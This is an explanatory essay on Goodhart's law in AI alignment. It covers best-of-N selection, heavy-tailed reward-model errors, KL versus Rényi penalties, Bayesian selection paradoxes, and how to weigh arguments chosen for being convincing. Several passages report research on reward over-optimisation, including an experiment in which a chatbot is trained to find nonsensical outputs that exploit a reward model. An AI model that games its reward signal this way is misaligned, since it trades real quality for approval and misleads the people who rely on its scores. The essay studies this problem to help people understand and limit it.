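Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence. One version takes the logarithm of the average probability ratio, whereas KL averages the logarithms, so it gives much more weight to a few outputs that have become vastly more likely. In the example above, the change with a KL divergence of 0.15 has a Rényi divergence of about 11.5, and the one with a KL divergence of 0.0003 has a Rényi divergence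 of about 18. They prove that for a broad family of heavy tails, limiting this divergence also limits how far average approval can rise. That rules out runaway scores, but it doesn't show that quality improves. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports a guarantee about quality, using a closely related penalty on how often a system ends up in each situation. The guarantee relies on the paper's own definition of when a reward is open to exploitation.

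### Are the errors heavy-tailed in practice?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of reward models, which are trained to predict people's ratings. One such model, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 chatbot-generated texts, and the scores looked approximately normal. The researchers also searched for the highest-scoring text sequences. A chatbot that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13. This suggests that the model's errors were light-tailed too, since a light-tailed total rarely has a heavy-tailed part. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and the result concerns the reward model's scores, not the errors of the people it imitates.

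Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by making the tails heavy. They trained a small chatbot against a small reward model after raising each score to a power of up to ten while keeping its sign, and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for quality. With the KL penalty and the exaggerated scores, the stronger model's rating rose and then collapsed during training, whereas with the Rényi penalty it typically rose and levelled off. The transformation never changes which of two outputs scores higher, so best-of-N would have picked the same winners with or without it. The collapse came from the size of the scores, which matters when a model is trained for a high average score.

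In a second experiment, the researchers left the scores unaltered and trained a chatbot to search for sequences, including nonsensical ones, that exploited a reward model directly. Under the KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail, and a separate reward model's rating again rose and then fell. So a tail that looks light in ordinary samples may be a poor guide to what an aggressive search will find. Both experiments, though, used another reward model, with its own errors, as a stand-in for quality.

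The shape of the tail also varies between questions. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated it separately for 500 prompts and found large differences, so a degree of selection that is safe for one question may be too much for another. Their scores run from 0 to 1, and they call a tail "heavy" when many candidates score near the maximum. Kwa and colleagues' definition can't apply to bounded scores, which rule out catastrophic Goodhart as they define it. A marketing output can still win under a bounded score, though, because it only needs to be at the top of the scale.

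### Why should divergence do harm?

In catastrophic Goodhart, quality falls back to the average, but marketing outputs are far worse than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, where over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, where it is harmful.

Errors that are independent of quality can't make selection above a threshold harmful on average. A better output needs less error in its favor to reach any given score, so it is always at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. Selection can do harm only if low-quality outputs tend to be the ones that are greatly overestimated.

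Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which selecting for higher scores drives expected quality toward zero, the worst possible value. The errors in the score are heavy-tailed, and the worst outputs tend to get the largest errors. As the required score m rises, expected quality falls in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. If b is 3, doubling the required score cuts expected quality to a quarter. Quality falls faster when the tail is lighter because a huge error is then stronger evidence that the output is very bad. The construction proves that selection can have this effect, but not that it usually does.

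Stuart Armstrong, who came up with marketing worlds, raised a puzzle about why anyone should expect it to. Take any U and V that agree in ordinary cases, and define a new goal

V′ = 2U − V.

V′ also agrees with U in ordinary cases, but wherever V falls short of U, V′ exceeds U by the same amount. The marketing outputs with U = 6 and V = −5 have V′ = 17. Among the ordinary outputs in that example, V′ correlates slightly better with U than V does, at 0.93. Selecting for U is therefore disastrous for someone who cares about V, but unexpectedly good for someone who cares about V′. Armstrong calls this a reverse Goodhart problem. Since V′ is hardly more difficult to define than V, he concludes that people who expect disaster must be assuming something specific about human values.

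Critics replied that Armstrong had built V′ out of U, so the goal was made to fit the measure. Someone who picks a measure because it has tracked her goal so far has no reason to expect such a fit. The reply is fair, but it only explains why reverse Goodhart should be rare. If nothing connects U and V outside the familiar range, V should drift back towards its average, and the result would be neutral again.

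Selecting for approval can raise quality while there are unused resources, then lower it once gaining more approval means giving up something else that matters. Suppose a journalist has ten hours for an article. She spends two on style and four on checking facts, and wastes the other four. Let s be the hours on style and f the hours on checking, and suppose that quality is √s + √f but readers notice only the style, so approval is √s. Her article starts with a quality of 3.41. If she wants more approval, she first puts her idle hours into style, and quality rises to 4.45. After that, every extra hour on style has to come from checking. When all ten hours go to style, approval is at its highest but quality is 3.16, lower than when she started.

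In this example, approval and quality rise together until the journalist runs out of idle hours. Armstrong's marketing worlds depend on the same competition for resources. Kwa and colleagues also point to such trade-offs, citing Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of limited resources, and use dependence between error and quality to explain why quality falls in the experiments described later even though reward models appear to have light tails. Without the competition, selecting for approval can also improve quality. If polishing a paragraph makes the journalist notice gaps in her evidence, readers who reward style also get better facts.

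Arbital gives an example in which the best outputs get more approval than usual but are not selected because other outputs get even more. Suppose an AI maximises smiles because people smile when they are happy. A world of happy people would contain more smiles than today's, but a world filled with microscopic smiley faces would contain vastly more smiles and no happiness. Pursuing V (happiness) therefore raises U (smiles) somewhat, while pursuing U can destroy V, because U peaks elsewhere.

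Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, goes further and proposes a "strong version" of Goodhart's law, in which optimising a measure effectively enough worsens the thing it measures. He bases it on overfitting, in which a system learns the quirks of its training examples. Its performance on new examples at first improves along with its performance in training, then often gets much worse. He thinks standardised tests in schools can make education worse in the same way. He also points out that the optimizer's curse accounts for a growing gap between U and V but not for a fall in V.

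Sohl-Dickstein's own illustration shows that the strong version of Goodhart's law has exceptions. He fits models with 4, 10 and 10,000 adjustable parameters to the same ten data points. The smallest model can't fit the points exactly. The ten-parameter model can, but only by taking extreme values everywhere else. The largest fits every point and stays smooth in between. Making a system far more capable than its task requires can therefore prevent this problem. Sohl-Dickstein says this works surprisingly well in machine learning, though he thinks it would be a terrible way to fix institutions.

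*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that under strong optimisation the harmful case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The example with marketing outputs supports the second claim. Someone who tests best-of-100 a few dozen times will probably never see a marketing output, and her results won't show what happens at best-of-10,000. The first claim has less support. The paper reasons that favourable outcomes require narrow conditions and that, without a mathematical description of the gap between measure and goal, a harmless gap looks the same as a harmful one. But being unable to tell the two apart isn't evidence that the gap is harmful. Expecting harm requires a reason to think that improving what people reward comes at the expense of what they overlook.

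## Once an output has been examined, can its origin still count against it?

Any reason to hold an output's origin against it concerns how approval relates to quality among the candidates. Suppose a reader already knows that relation, including for marketing outputs. She examines an output, judges how good it seems, and works out how good things that seem this good usually are. It is hard to see what she would then gain from learning that the output was chosen over 999 others. This is the strongest objection to the thesis that selection makes an output suspect. It is fully consistent with the optimizer's curse, yet it implies that a reader who has examined an output can ignore its origin.

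### The score screens off the selection

Fact A screens off fact B from fact C if, once we know A, learning B gives us no more information about C. A parcel's weight screens off its contents from its postage, since the clerk charges the same for two kilos of books as for two kilos of shoes. According to the objection, an output's score screens off the selection process from the output's quality.

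The proof is short. Take N candidates, each with its own score U and quality V, drawn independently from the same pool, and let the highest score win. If candidate 1 wins with a score of u, then U₁ = u and all the other scores are below u. The other scores have no connection with candidate 1's score or quality, so

E[V₁ | U₁ = u, U₂ < u, …, U_N < u] = E[V₁ | U₁ = u].

The right-hand side doesn't contain N, and the same argument works for whichever candidate wins.

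In the model where quality and error both follow a standard bell curve, the best of 1,000 candidates scores 4.58 on average. A lone candidate scores that high only about once in 1,700 tries. A candidate that scores 4.58 has an expected quality of 2.29, whether it was the best of 1,000 or the only one.

Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, gives a version that doesn't depend on picking the highest score. Suppose an editor publishes every essay that scores above 3. A reader who sees a score of 4.58 already knows it is above 3, so learning about the cutoff tells her nothing more about the essay.

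Both versions require the selector to have used only what the reader can see. ImageNet-A breaks this condition because its builders kept only photographs that the classifier got wrong. Anyone who knows that a photograph comes from that set knows that the classifier's label for it is wrong, however high the classifier's confidence. The lobbyist who filtered draft policies by what they did for his client also used information that the committee's scores left out. In such cases, an output's origin still counts after the reader has examined it.

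### Dawid's selection paradox

Statisticians know this objection as a paradox that Philip Dawid published in 1994. Frequentists judge a method by how often it would go wrong over many repetitions, and they require a correction when someone looks at the data before deciding which result to analyse. Bayesians start with a prior, which describes their beliefs before seeing the data, and update it. Dawid pointed out that Bayesians need no correction here, because their conclusions are "already fully conditioned on the data". Yet a Bayesian with a vague prior can get the same numbers as a frequentist who forgot the correction, and everyone agrees that the frequentist's numbers are wrong.

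Dawid saw nothing illogical in the Bayesian answer, but he was suspicious of the priors that people use for convenience. Stephen Senn (2008) explained what is odd about these priors in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*. He imagined ten drugs whose true effects follow a standard normal distribution, measured with an error variance of 4, so that a drug's expected true effect is a fifth of its measured effect. He simulated 1,000 such experiments, picking a drug at random in half of them and the drug with the highest measurement in the other half. The drugs picked for their high measurements had higher measurements than the random picks, but the slope of the line relating true effects to measured ones was similar, at 0.20 for the former and 0.19 for the latter. Senn attributed the difference to chance.

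Senn explains that anyone who can write down such a prior may be unsure about any one drug but claims to be certain about the whole population of drugs. In *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* (2012), he described such priors as "infinitely informative about themselves". He later illustrated this in a guest post, *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, by drawing random values from a bell curve and trying to recover the curve from them. Ten or a hundred values gave a poor estimate, and a thousand gave only a fair one. So someone who knows the curve in advance has, in effect, already seen the true effects of thousands of drugs, each measured with enormous samples. The other nine drugs in the experiment add practically nothing to that knowledge, and it makes no difference how many the winner beat.

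(Senn adds that the answer changes if the ten results are all measurements of one drug, a case that matters for arguments and comes up in the next section.)

The objection therefore holds for a reader who knows the pool of outputs as well as Senn's imaginary Bayesian knows drugs. But hardly anyone has checked the true quality of thousands of similar outputs.

### What the losing candidates reveal

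Senn used a hierarchical prior to describe a less knowledgeable reader. In it, his ten drugs belong to one chemical family whose average effect, φ, is unknown. This average is drawn from a bell curve with variance 1 − γ², and each drug's true effect varies around φ with variance γ². Similarly, a reader trying an unfamiliar chatbot doesn't know how good its answers are in general.

Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, calculated the exact consequences with γ² set to 0.5 and the error variance kept at 4. A drug tested alone that scored 3.25 has an expected true effect of 0.65. If the reader also learns that the drug was the best of ten, but nothing else about the other nine, the figure drops to 0.40. It drops because an average family would often produce a 3.25 among ten drugs, so the score is weaker evidence that the whole family is good. Here the number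 of losing candidates counts against the winner even though the reader knows its score.

The number matters because it is indirect evidence about scores that the reader can't see. Senn shows that if she sees all ten, it no longer matters whether the drug she is asking about came first or fourth. The other drugs' scores still matter, and they can raise or lower its expected effect. In one of his examples the error variance is 0.5, one drug scores 3 and the others average 1. Judged alone, the drug has an expected effect of 2. With 99 other drugs, that falls to about 1.01 if all the drugs in a family are equally good (γ² = 0). If most of the variation is within families (γ² = 0.75), it rises to about 2.19, because the reader would have expected the rest of the family to be even worse.

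Learning only that an output won can also raise the reader's estimate. Lu and Deng allow the candidates to share errors as well as quality, as they would if one rater scored all ten in a generous mood. Suppose the candidates' qualities are unrelated but half of the error variance is shared. A lone score of 3.25 still implies an expected quality of 0.65, but the same score implies about 0.94 if it was the best of ten. A lone high score might mean that the rater was generous, but if she had been very generous, one of the other nine would probably have scored higher. When the candidates share quality and error in equal proportion, the two effects cancel, and knowing about the selection again doesn't change the estimate.

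So a reader who doesn't know the pool can learn something from the selection process, but it need not be bad news.

### Selection magnifies mistakes in the prior

In a later short comment under Senn's guest post, Dawid wrote that when people choose what to ask about after seeing the data, especially by picking the best of something, the sensitivity of the answer to the prior "can be enormously inflated". A convenient, uncritical choice of prior may then lead to conclusions that people "simply should not believe".

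Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, explain the problem with an example of Dawid's. An analyst sees a score only if it is above zero. The score's error has a standard deviation of one, and her prior for quality is a bell curve around zero with standard deviation λ, so she estimates quality by multiplying the score by λ²/(1 + λ²). If the score is 3, her estimate is 1.5 when λ is 1 and 2.97 when λ is 10. With the larger λ, she assumes that quality is probably far from zero and that luck explains little of a high score, even though such a wide prior looks like a modest admission of ignorance. Without selection, this assumption does little harm because the data soon outweigh the prior, but under selection it amounts to assuming that no correction is necessary.

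Yekutieli measured the effect of selection by simulating 100,000 quantities, most of them very close to zero, each measured with an error of standard deviation one. He calculated a range for each quantity that should contain its true value 95% of the time. With a flat prior, which treats all values as equally likely, the ranges contained the true value in 95.1% of all cases, but in only 65.4% of the 932 cases with the most extreme measurements. With the correct prior, the figure for those 932 was 95.3%. For one of them, which measured 3.40, the flat prior gave an estimate of 3.40 and the correct prior gave 1.68. An analyst who tested the flat prior on random cases would have found nothing wrong, even though its ranges missed the true value in about a third of the cases anyone was likely to look at.

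The problem arises at Meta, where staff use the same online experiments both to choose changes and to estimate how well they work. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work at Meta, describe Bayesian methods as arguably especially sensitive to the prior under selection. They designed their own method to reduce that sensitivity.

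This problem can be severe in the pool where one output in 10,000 is a marketing output. A reader who doesn't know that such outputs exist applies the bell curve to a score of 6 and expects a quality of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, but the actual quality is −5. The correct estimate is −5 whether the output was the only candidate or the best of 10,000, so the screening-off proof still holds. But selecting the best of 10,000 raises the chance of getting a marketing output from 1 in 10,000 to 63%. On average, the reader therefore overestimates quality by about 0.001 when the outputs are unselected and by about 6.6 when each is the best of 10,000.

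How surprising a reader finds a score of 6 depends on what she knows about the selection. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes in its analysis of best-of-N that, for scores with a standard normal distribution, the average highest score among N candidates is at most √(2 ln N). This limit is 4.3 for 10,000 candidates and reaches 6 only with more than 60 million. A reader who knows nothing about the selection could assume the output was the best of some immense number. If she learns that there were only 10,000 candidates, she has to consider that her assumptions about the pool are wrong.

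That clue disappears if marketing outputs score only 4 and all scores are rounded to whole numbers. About 30% of the outputs that score 4 are then marketing outputs, so an output scoring 4 has an expected quality of about 0.8. A reader who doesn't know about marketing outputs would expect about 3.4. The correct figure again doesn't depend on N. But selection makes the reader's mistake far more common, because a single output scores 4 only about once in 3,000 times, while the best of 10,000 scores 4 about 93% of the time.

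Here, learning that an output beat thousands of others doesn't by itself give a reader who suspects her prior a reason to lower her estimate further. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the pool contains marketing outputs at that rate or contains none. The correct expected quality is 1.87 if a lone output scores 4, and 2.05 if the best of 10,000 does. A lone 4 is a surprise that marketing outputs would help explain, while the best of 10,000 would probably have scored 4 without them. Knowing about the selection does give her a stronger reason to find out what the pool contains, since she will need the answer almost every time.

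### Correcting for selection anyway

Some statisticians would correct for selection in the calculation itself. A Bayesian normally weights each possible quality v by its prior probability and by how well it explains the score. The corrected version also divides by s(v), the probability that an output of quality v gets selected, so qualities that rarely get through receive more weight. Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, proposes basing conclusions on the distribution of cases that pass selection, and notes that the resulting change can be read as a different prior. Rasines and Young favour the corrected version because uncorrected estimates do badly for low-quality cases that happen to pass, even when the prior is right on average.

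Yekutieli's example of college admissions shows how correcting for selection can make an estimate worse. Students' abilities follow a standard bell curve, each exam score is the student's ability plus an error with the same spread, and the college admits everyone who scores above zero. If an admitted student scored 1, the uncorrected estimate of the student's ability is 0.5 and the corrected one is 0.10. For a professor whose students each took the exam once, 0.5 is right on average, because most of the weak students failed and never reached the class. The corrected estimate would suit a school where every student retakes the exam until they pass.

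The correction can be drastic. In one of Yekutieli's calculations, which uses a flat prior, a case that scores 3.40 against a bar of 3.111 gets a corrected estimate of −2.87, with a range from −15.41 to 3.91. The method ignores the fact that the case passed and uses only how far it passed, which here provides almost no information.

This is close to the thesis's advice to set aside a favourable reading because the process would have delivered anything that won approval. That advice is sound if every claim, however bad, is sure to get through eventually. But in best-of-N, a bad candidate usually loses to a better one, so winning is evidence in an output's favour, and a reader who ignores that evidence will be too pessimistic on average.

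### When the rule depends on quality

The screening-off proof also assumes that the choice of selection rule is unrelated to the quality of what is selected. Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, examine this assumption in clinical trials. Two investigators test the same treatment. Investigator A always collects ten observations, while Investigator B checks the average after five and stops if it is above a threshold. In the simulated trial, the average after five is 0.77, which is not high enough to stop, so both investigators end up with the same ten observations, averaging 0.88. On the usual Bayesian analysis, B's willingness to stop early is irrelevant, and both estimate the treatment's effect at 0.89.

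Kristensen and Parner then suppose that investigators set higher thresholds for treatments that are better, perhaps because they already know something about them. In their example, the threshold is typically half a point below the true effect. B carried on, so the threshold must have been above 0.77, which suggests that the true effect is above about 1.3. B's estimate rises to 1.62, closer to the true value of 2, while A's stays at 0.89. Kristensen and Parner chose a very tight link between threshold and effect, so we can learn little about real trials from the size of this difference. The example still shows that two people can have the same data and the same prior for the effect and be right to disagree because of how they collected the data.

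Something similar could happen with AI outputs. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that drawing more candidates raises the expected score but takes more computation. A developer might therefore draw a thousand candidates only for questions that she expects to be difficult for the system. If high scores are less reliable on difficult questions, a reader who knows an output's score still has reason to trust it less when it was chosen from a thousand candidates.

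### What readers of AI outputs usually don't know

Most people who read a chatbot's reply never see its score. If they know only that the reply was selected, they have to judge it mostly by the selection process. Being the highest-scoring of 1,000 counts in a reply's favor in the simple bell-curve model, but being the highest-scoring of 10,000 counts against it in the pool with marketing outputs.

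Knowing only that something passed can be especially misleading when most candidates are bad. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that seem to help. A change that makes the system worse by an amount e, measured with an error of standard deviation e, will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, the measurement overstates its value by about 1.53e on average. Someone who knows only that the system accepted the change can't tell whether its measured benefit was small or large.

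How much the selection should affect a reader's opinion of a reply depends on whether she makes the same errors as the evaluator. If her errors are exactly the same, her opinion matches the evaluator's score, and the selection adds nothing. If her errors are independent of the evaluator's, the selection works as a second opinion. Suppose that quality, her error and the evaluator's error all follow standard bell curves, and she gives a reply a 2. Its expected quality is 1 if nobody selected it and about 1.9 if it was the evaluator's favourite out of 100. In this model, learning that other people liked the reply best should make her trust it more. Most readers are probably somewhere between these two cases, since people tend to share some of the same bad reasons for liking things.

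What the selector measured also matters. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* points out that reward models may represent human preferences or measure correctness in mathematics and coding. A program chosen from a hundred because it passed a good set of tests has a much more trustworthy origin than an essay chosen from a hundred because people liked it. A reader who can't judge code has good reason to ask which kind of selection produced it.

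Readers' priors are likely to be worst for outputs that are hard to check, such as plans to reform a museum, because readers may never find out how good any of those outputs were.

Training on approval raises a different problem, because it changes the pool of outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always the best choice for best-of-N, which only selects from the pool, but can do worse in training than a less accurate one.

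Even so, training doesn't have to change what a score means. With the usual penalty for straying from the original model, the best possible trained model produces output x with probability

π(x) = π₀(x)e^(U(x)/β)/Z,

where π₀ is the original model, β is the strength of the penalty and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Two outputs with the same score become more common by the same factor. The mix of good and bad at each score therefore stays as it was, and a reader who understood the original model's scores can still use them.

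However, real training changes habits that affect many outputs at once, much as the voice coach made all hundred speakers sound confident. If training raises every output's score by one point without improving any of them, an output that scores 4.58 has an expected quality of 1.79 instead of 2.29. The reader can make that correction only if she knows about the training or has learned from experience how the trained system's scores relate to quality.

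Many readers won't have that experience. They learned to judge writing by reading what people wrote, and a person's fluent, well-organised answer was fair evidence that the person knew the subject. If developers have trained a chatbot to be fluent about everything, its fluency is no longer evidence of knowledge, and a reader who relies on it will overrate every answer she gets, including those that weren't chosen over another draft.

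## What is an argument worth if it was chosen for being convincing?

When the drafts are different answers, a reader who knows the pool they came from can ignore how many the winner beat, because the losers don't affect its quality. But when someone settles on a conclusion first and then looks for the best argument for it, the discarded arguments matter too, because they bear on the same claim.

Senn draws this distinction in his guest post on Dawid's paradox. After the case of ten different treatments, he imagines an analyst who takes 200 measurements of a single treatment, splits them at random into ten groups of 20, and reports only the group with the highest average. Even a strict Bayesian has to take this selection into account, because the highest of ten averages is usually too high, and the nine omitted groups measured the same effect and came out lower.

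The difference shows up in the formula for updating on a selected argument. Let f₁(x) be the probability density of an argument having strength x if the claim is true, and F₁(x) the chance that an argument is weaker than x. Let f₀ and F₀ be the same quantities for a false claim. A reader who sees the best of k independent arguments, with strength x, should multiply the odds of the claim (the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false) by

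f₁(x)/f₀(x) × [F₁(x)/F₀(x)]^(k−1).

The first factor is what the argument would be worth if it were the only one. The second comes from the k − 1 arguments that turned out weaker. If true claims tend to have stronger arguments, F₁ is smaller than F₀, so every extra attempt lowers the value of the argument she sees. There is no second factor when the attempts are different answers from a known pool.

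### The best of 20 attempts

Suppose a false claim passes some test 5% of the time and a true claim passes it 26% of the time. If an advocate makes one attempt and it passes, that multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 5.2. Now suppose the advocate makes several independent attempts and tells the reader only that his best one passed.

| Attempts | Chance of a pass if the claim is false | Chance of a pass if it is true | Odds rise by a factor of | Probability, starting from 50% |
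|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 26% | 5.2 | 84% |
| 5 | 23% | 78% | 3.4 | 77% |
| 20 | 64% | 99.8% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 100 | 99.4% | nearly 100% | 1.01 | 50% |

With 20 attempts, the advocate can usually produce an argument that passes, whether or not the claim is true. With 100, he almost always can, so the reader learns nothing from his success about whether the claim is true.

The other attempts are very informative, but the advocate keeps them to himself. If the reader learned that exactly one of the 20 had passed, she should divide the odds of the claim by about 22, since a true claim would usually pass about five times. If five had passed, she should multiply the odds by about 90.

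Often she doesn't know how many attempts the advocate made. If she thinks one and 20 are equally likely, hearing of a pass should multiply the odds by about 1.8. That is much closer to the 1.6 for 20 attempts than to the 5.2 for one, because the pass is itself a sign that he tried many times.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Twenty versions of one argument that all depend on the same premise are closer to a single attempt, so choosing the most convincing version reduces its value as evidence less.

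### When the reader can see how strong the argument is

A reader who sees how strong the argument is can do much better than one who knows only that it passed. The test above could arise if argument strengths followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for false claims and on 1 for true ones, and the pass mark were about 1.645. A lone argument of strength 3 should then raise the odds about 12 times, and one of the same strength chosen as the best of 20 should raise them about 8 times, so a very strong argument keeps most of its value.

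An argument that barely passes as convincing can count against its claim if it was the best of many. At a strength of 1.7, a lone argument raises the odds about 3.3 times, but if it was the best of 20, the reader should cut the odds to about a twenty-fourth of what they were. If the claim were true, there would be only a 0.4% chance that 20 attempts produced nothing stronger. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief*, a note on the website Gwern.net, uses a similar model to explain why people sometimes hold a view more firmly after hearing an argument against it. If they expect opponents to present their best material, a mediocre argument can be evidence for the view it attacks.

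Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, asked whether a reader is better off with the best of k observations than with one chosen at random, if she knows k and sees the value. One of their examples is the French *agrégation*, a competitive examination for teachers, in which candidates draw two subjects and speak on the one they prefer. The examiners know they are hearing the better of two performances.

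In the economists' argument, a reader accepts a claim when the evidence for it exceeds some cutoff. When she learns that she is seeing the best of k, she can raise the cutoff until she accepts false claims as often as before. Selection has helped her if she now accepts more true claims than before.

With the bell curves above, if she sees the best of 20, she has to raise her cutoff from 1.645 to about 2.80 to keep accepting only 5% of false claims. She then accepts 52% of true claims, up from 26%. Selection has made the evidence better, even though the person who selected it only wanted to persuade her.

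Now suppose the noise is exponential, so it is never negative and large values become rare more slowly than under a bell curve. A single observation of a true claim is then always at least 1. With a cutoff of 1, the reader accepts every true claim and 37% of false ones. If she sees the best of 20 instead, she has to raise the cutoff to about 3.8 to keep accepting only 37% of false claims, and she then rejects 28% of true ones.

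The difference comes from the upper tail, because selection pushes observations into it. Under normal noise, extreme values are very informative. An observation of 2 favours the true claim by a factor of 4.5, and an observation of 4 by a factor of 33. Under exponential noise, every value above 1 favours it by the same factor of about 2.7. Low values are the informative ones because they rule out a true claim, but the best of 20 is almost never low.

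Di Tillio and colleagues identify one noise distribution, the Gumbel, for which selection makes no difference. Its cumulative distribution function is exp(−e^(−x)), and the best of k draws has the same distribution shifted up by ln k. The reader can subtract ln k and have the same information as from a single unselected draw. Roughly, selection helps her if the noise has a thinner upper tail than the Gumbel and hurts her if it has a thicker one. With normal noise, the best of k reveals the truth completely as k grows without limit.

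This benefit is measured against seeing one random observation, not everything the advocate has. Under normal noise, someone who averaged all 20 observations would accept 99.8% of true claims at the same 5% error rate. The benefit also depends on how the advocate selects. If the advocate keeps trying until something passes a fixed threshold and then stops, the reader is worse off under normal noise too. The reader also has to know k, the number of attempts. If she believes she is seeing a lone observation when it is the best of 20, she accepts 64% of false claims. If she assumes 20 attempts when there was only one, she accepts about 4% of true claims.

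### Do people allow for selection?

Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, tested how well people make this kind of allowance at CIRANO, a research centre in Montreal. They simplified a model of biased medical trials from Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2017), in *Persuasion bias in science*. Two bins each held 50 balls of one colour, red or blue with equal chance. One player, the researcher, chose which bin to show the other, the evaluator. The evaluator could accept the project and collect a point for every red ball in both bins, or reject it and keep a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points. The researcher earned money only if the evaluator accepted.

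In half the rounds, the researcher chose blindly which bin to show. In the rest, he first looked into one bin in private. His best strategy was to show that bin if it was red and the other one if it wasn't, and researchers did this 84% of the time. If he always follows that strategy, the evaluator sees blue only when both bins are blue, so the project is worth nothing, compared with an average of 25 points if he had chosen blindly. When she sees red, it is worth 67 points on average instead of 75.

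Evaluators who could keep 10 points should therefore have accepted a blue bin from a blind researcher and rejected one from an informed researcher. They accepted 60% of the time when the researcher was blind and 43% when the researcher was informed. When a computer played the researcher and always followed the best strategy, acceptance fell from 88% to 37%. Evaluators who could keep 70 points should have switched from always accepting a red bin to always rejecting it. Their acceptance fell only from 51% to 46% with human researchers, and from 65% to 46% with the computer.

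People adjusted in the right direction, but not nearly enough. The result for red bins is the less serious of the two, since accepting a project worth 67 points instead of keeping 70 loses only 3 points. Practice may explain part of the change, because every session began with the blind rounds. Each version also had only 18 evaluators.

The researcher's meddling helped some evaluators and hurt others. Evaluators who could keep 40 points did better when he was informed, because they should accept whenever at least one bin is red, and his choice reveals exactly that. Those who could keep 70 did worse, because they needed both bins to be red, which his choice tended to obscure. Researchers gained at all three levels, although in theory they should sometimes have ended up worse off because a fully rational evaluator would distrust them.

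### The clever arguer

In these models, someone has measured the evidence, but Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* describes an advocate who works only with words. One of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and signs on the boxes give imperfect clues to which one. For example, a blue stamp is more common on boxes with diamonds. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever box's owner pays him more. The owner of box B pays more, so the arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper. He then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B and leaves out the rest.

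Yudkowsky compares the arguer with a curious inquirer who lists all the signs, works out a probability and only then writes it at the bottom. The inquirer's conclusion depends on the boxes, but the arguer's is "evidence only of which owner paid the higher bid", whatever he adds above it.

Yudkowsky meant this mainly as a warning about one's own thinking. If someone decides not to repair his brakes and then looks for reasons, those reasons don't make him any safer. A listener's position is different because she also hears the reasons. The blogger dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, replies that convincing arguments are usually harder to make for false claims than for true ones, so a convincing case is still evidence, though weak. In the best-of-20 example, the advocate had decided what to argue before he began, and the odds still rose by a factor of 1.6.

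Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates the listener's problem with a coin that is equally likely to be biased towards heads, landing heads two-thirds of the time, or towards tails, landing heads one-third of the time. A speaker flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says that the probability that the coin is biased towards heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. The probability is 89% if the speaker picked those three flips before seeing the results. It is 59% if the speaker reports three heads at random whenever there are at least three. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability is 6%.

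So the listener should update on the fact that a speaker with this way of choosing said the fourth flip was heads, rather than on the fact that it was heads. The same principle explains the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens an empty door after a contestant has picked another one. The contestant should switch doors if the host always reveals an empty door, but not if he opens one only when her first choice was right.

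### When silence is evidence

If a listener knows that an advocate will say everything that helps his case, what he leaves out is also evidence. In the comments under his essay, Yudkowsky says that a listener's belief should start at 50% and rise with each point a clever arguer makes, then drop sharply when the arguer says "Therefore", because the listener now knows he has run out of points. Another commenter adds that belief can fall sooner if the arguer opens with weak points, since people usually lead with their best.

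*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't misreport them, and a buyer who can tell when he is concealing something. Suppose products have grades from 1 to 10. If buyers took silence to mean an average grade of 5.5, every salesman with a 6 or better would reveal his grade. Buyers would then take silence to mean an average of 3, so salesmen with a 4 or 5 would reveal theirs too. This continues until buyers take silence to mean a grade of 1.

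Milgrom proves the general result more directly. Every salesman can reveal everything, so none will give a report that makes the buyer value his product less than she would if she knew all the facts. A rational buyer is right on average, so she can't overvalue some products without undervaluing others. Since no product is undervalued, none is overvalued either, and salesmen in effect disclose everything relevant. Milgrom notes that the economist Sanford Grossman had already given essentially the same argument.

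Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only k of the salesman's N facts. The salesman then reports the k most favourable, and she assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one he reported. Di Tillio and colleagues show that a busy reader may even prefer such a limit. If the sender can gather observations easily but the reader needs time to study each one, asking for just one encourages the sender to search through many, and the best of many is very informative when the noise is normally distributed.

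All this depends on the buyer knowing that the salesman has more to say. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a salesman whose tests sometimes give inconclusive results. He announces high quality when he finds it and stays silent when he finds low quality. Buyers can't tell his silence from that of a salesman who learned nothing, so they overestimate what he is selling. Similarly, readers of a persuasive essay usually can't tell whether the writer omitted an objection because he had no answer to it or because he never thought of it.

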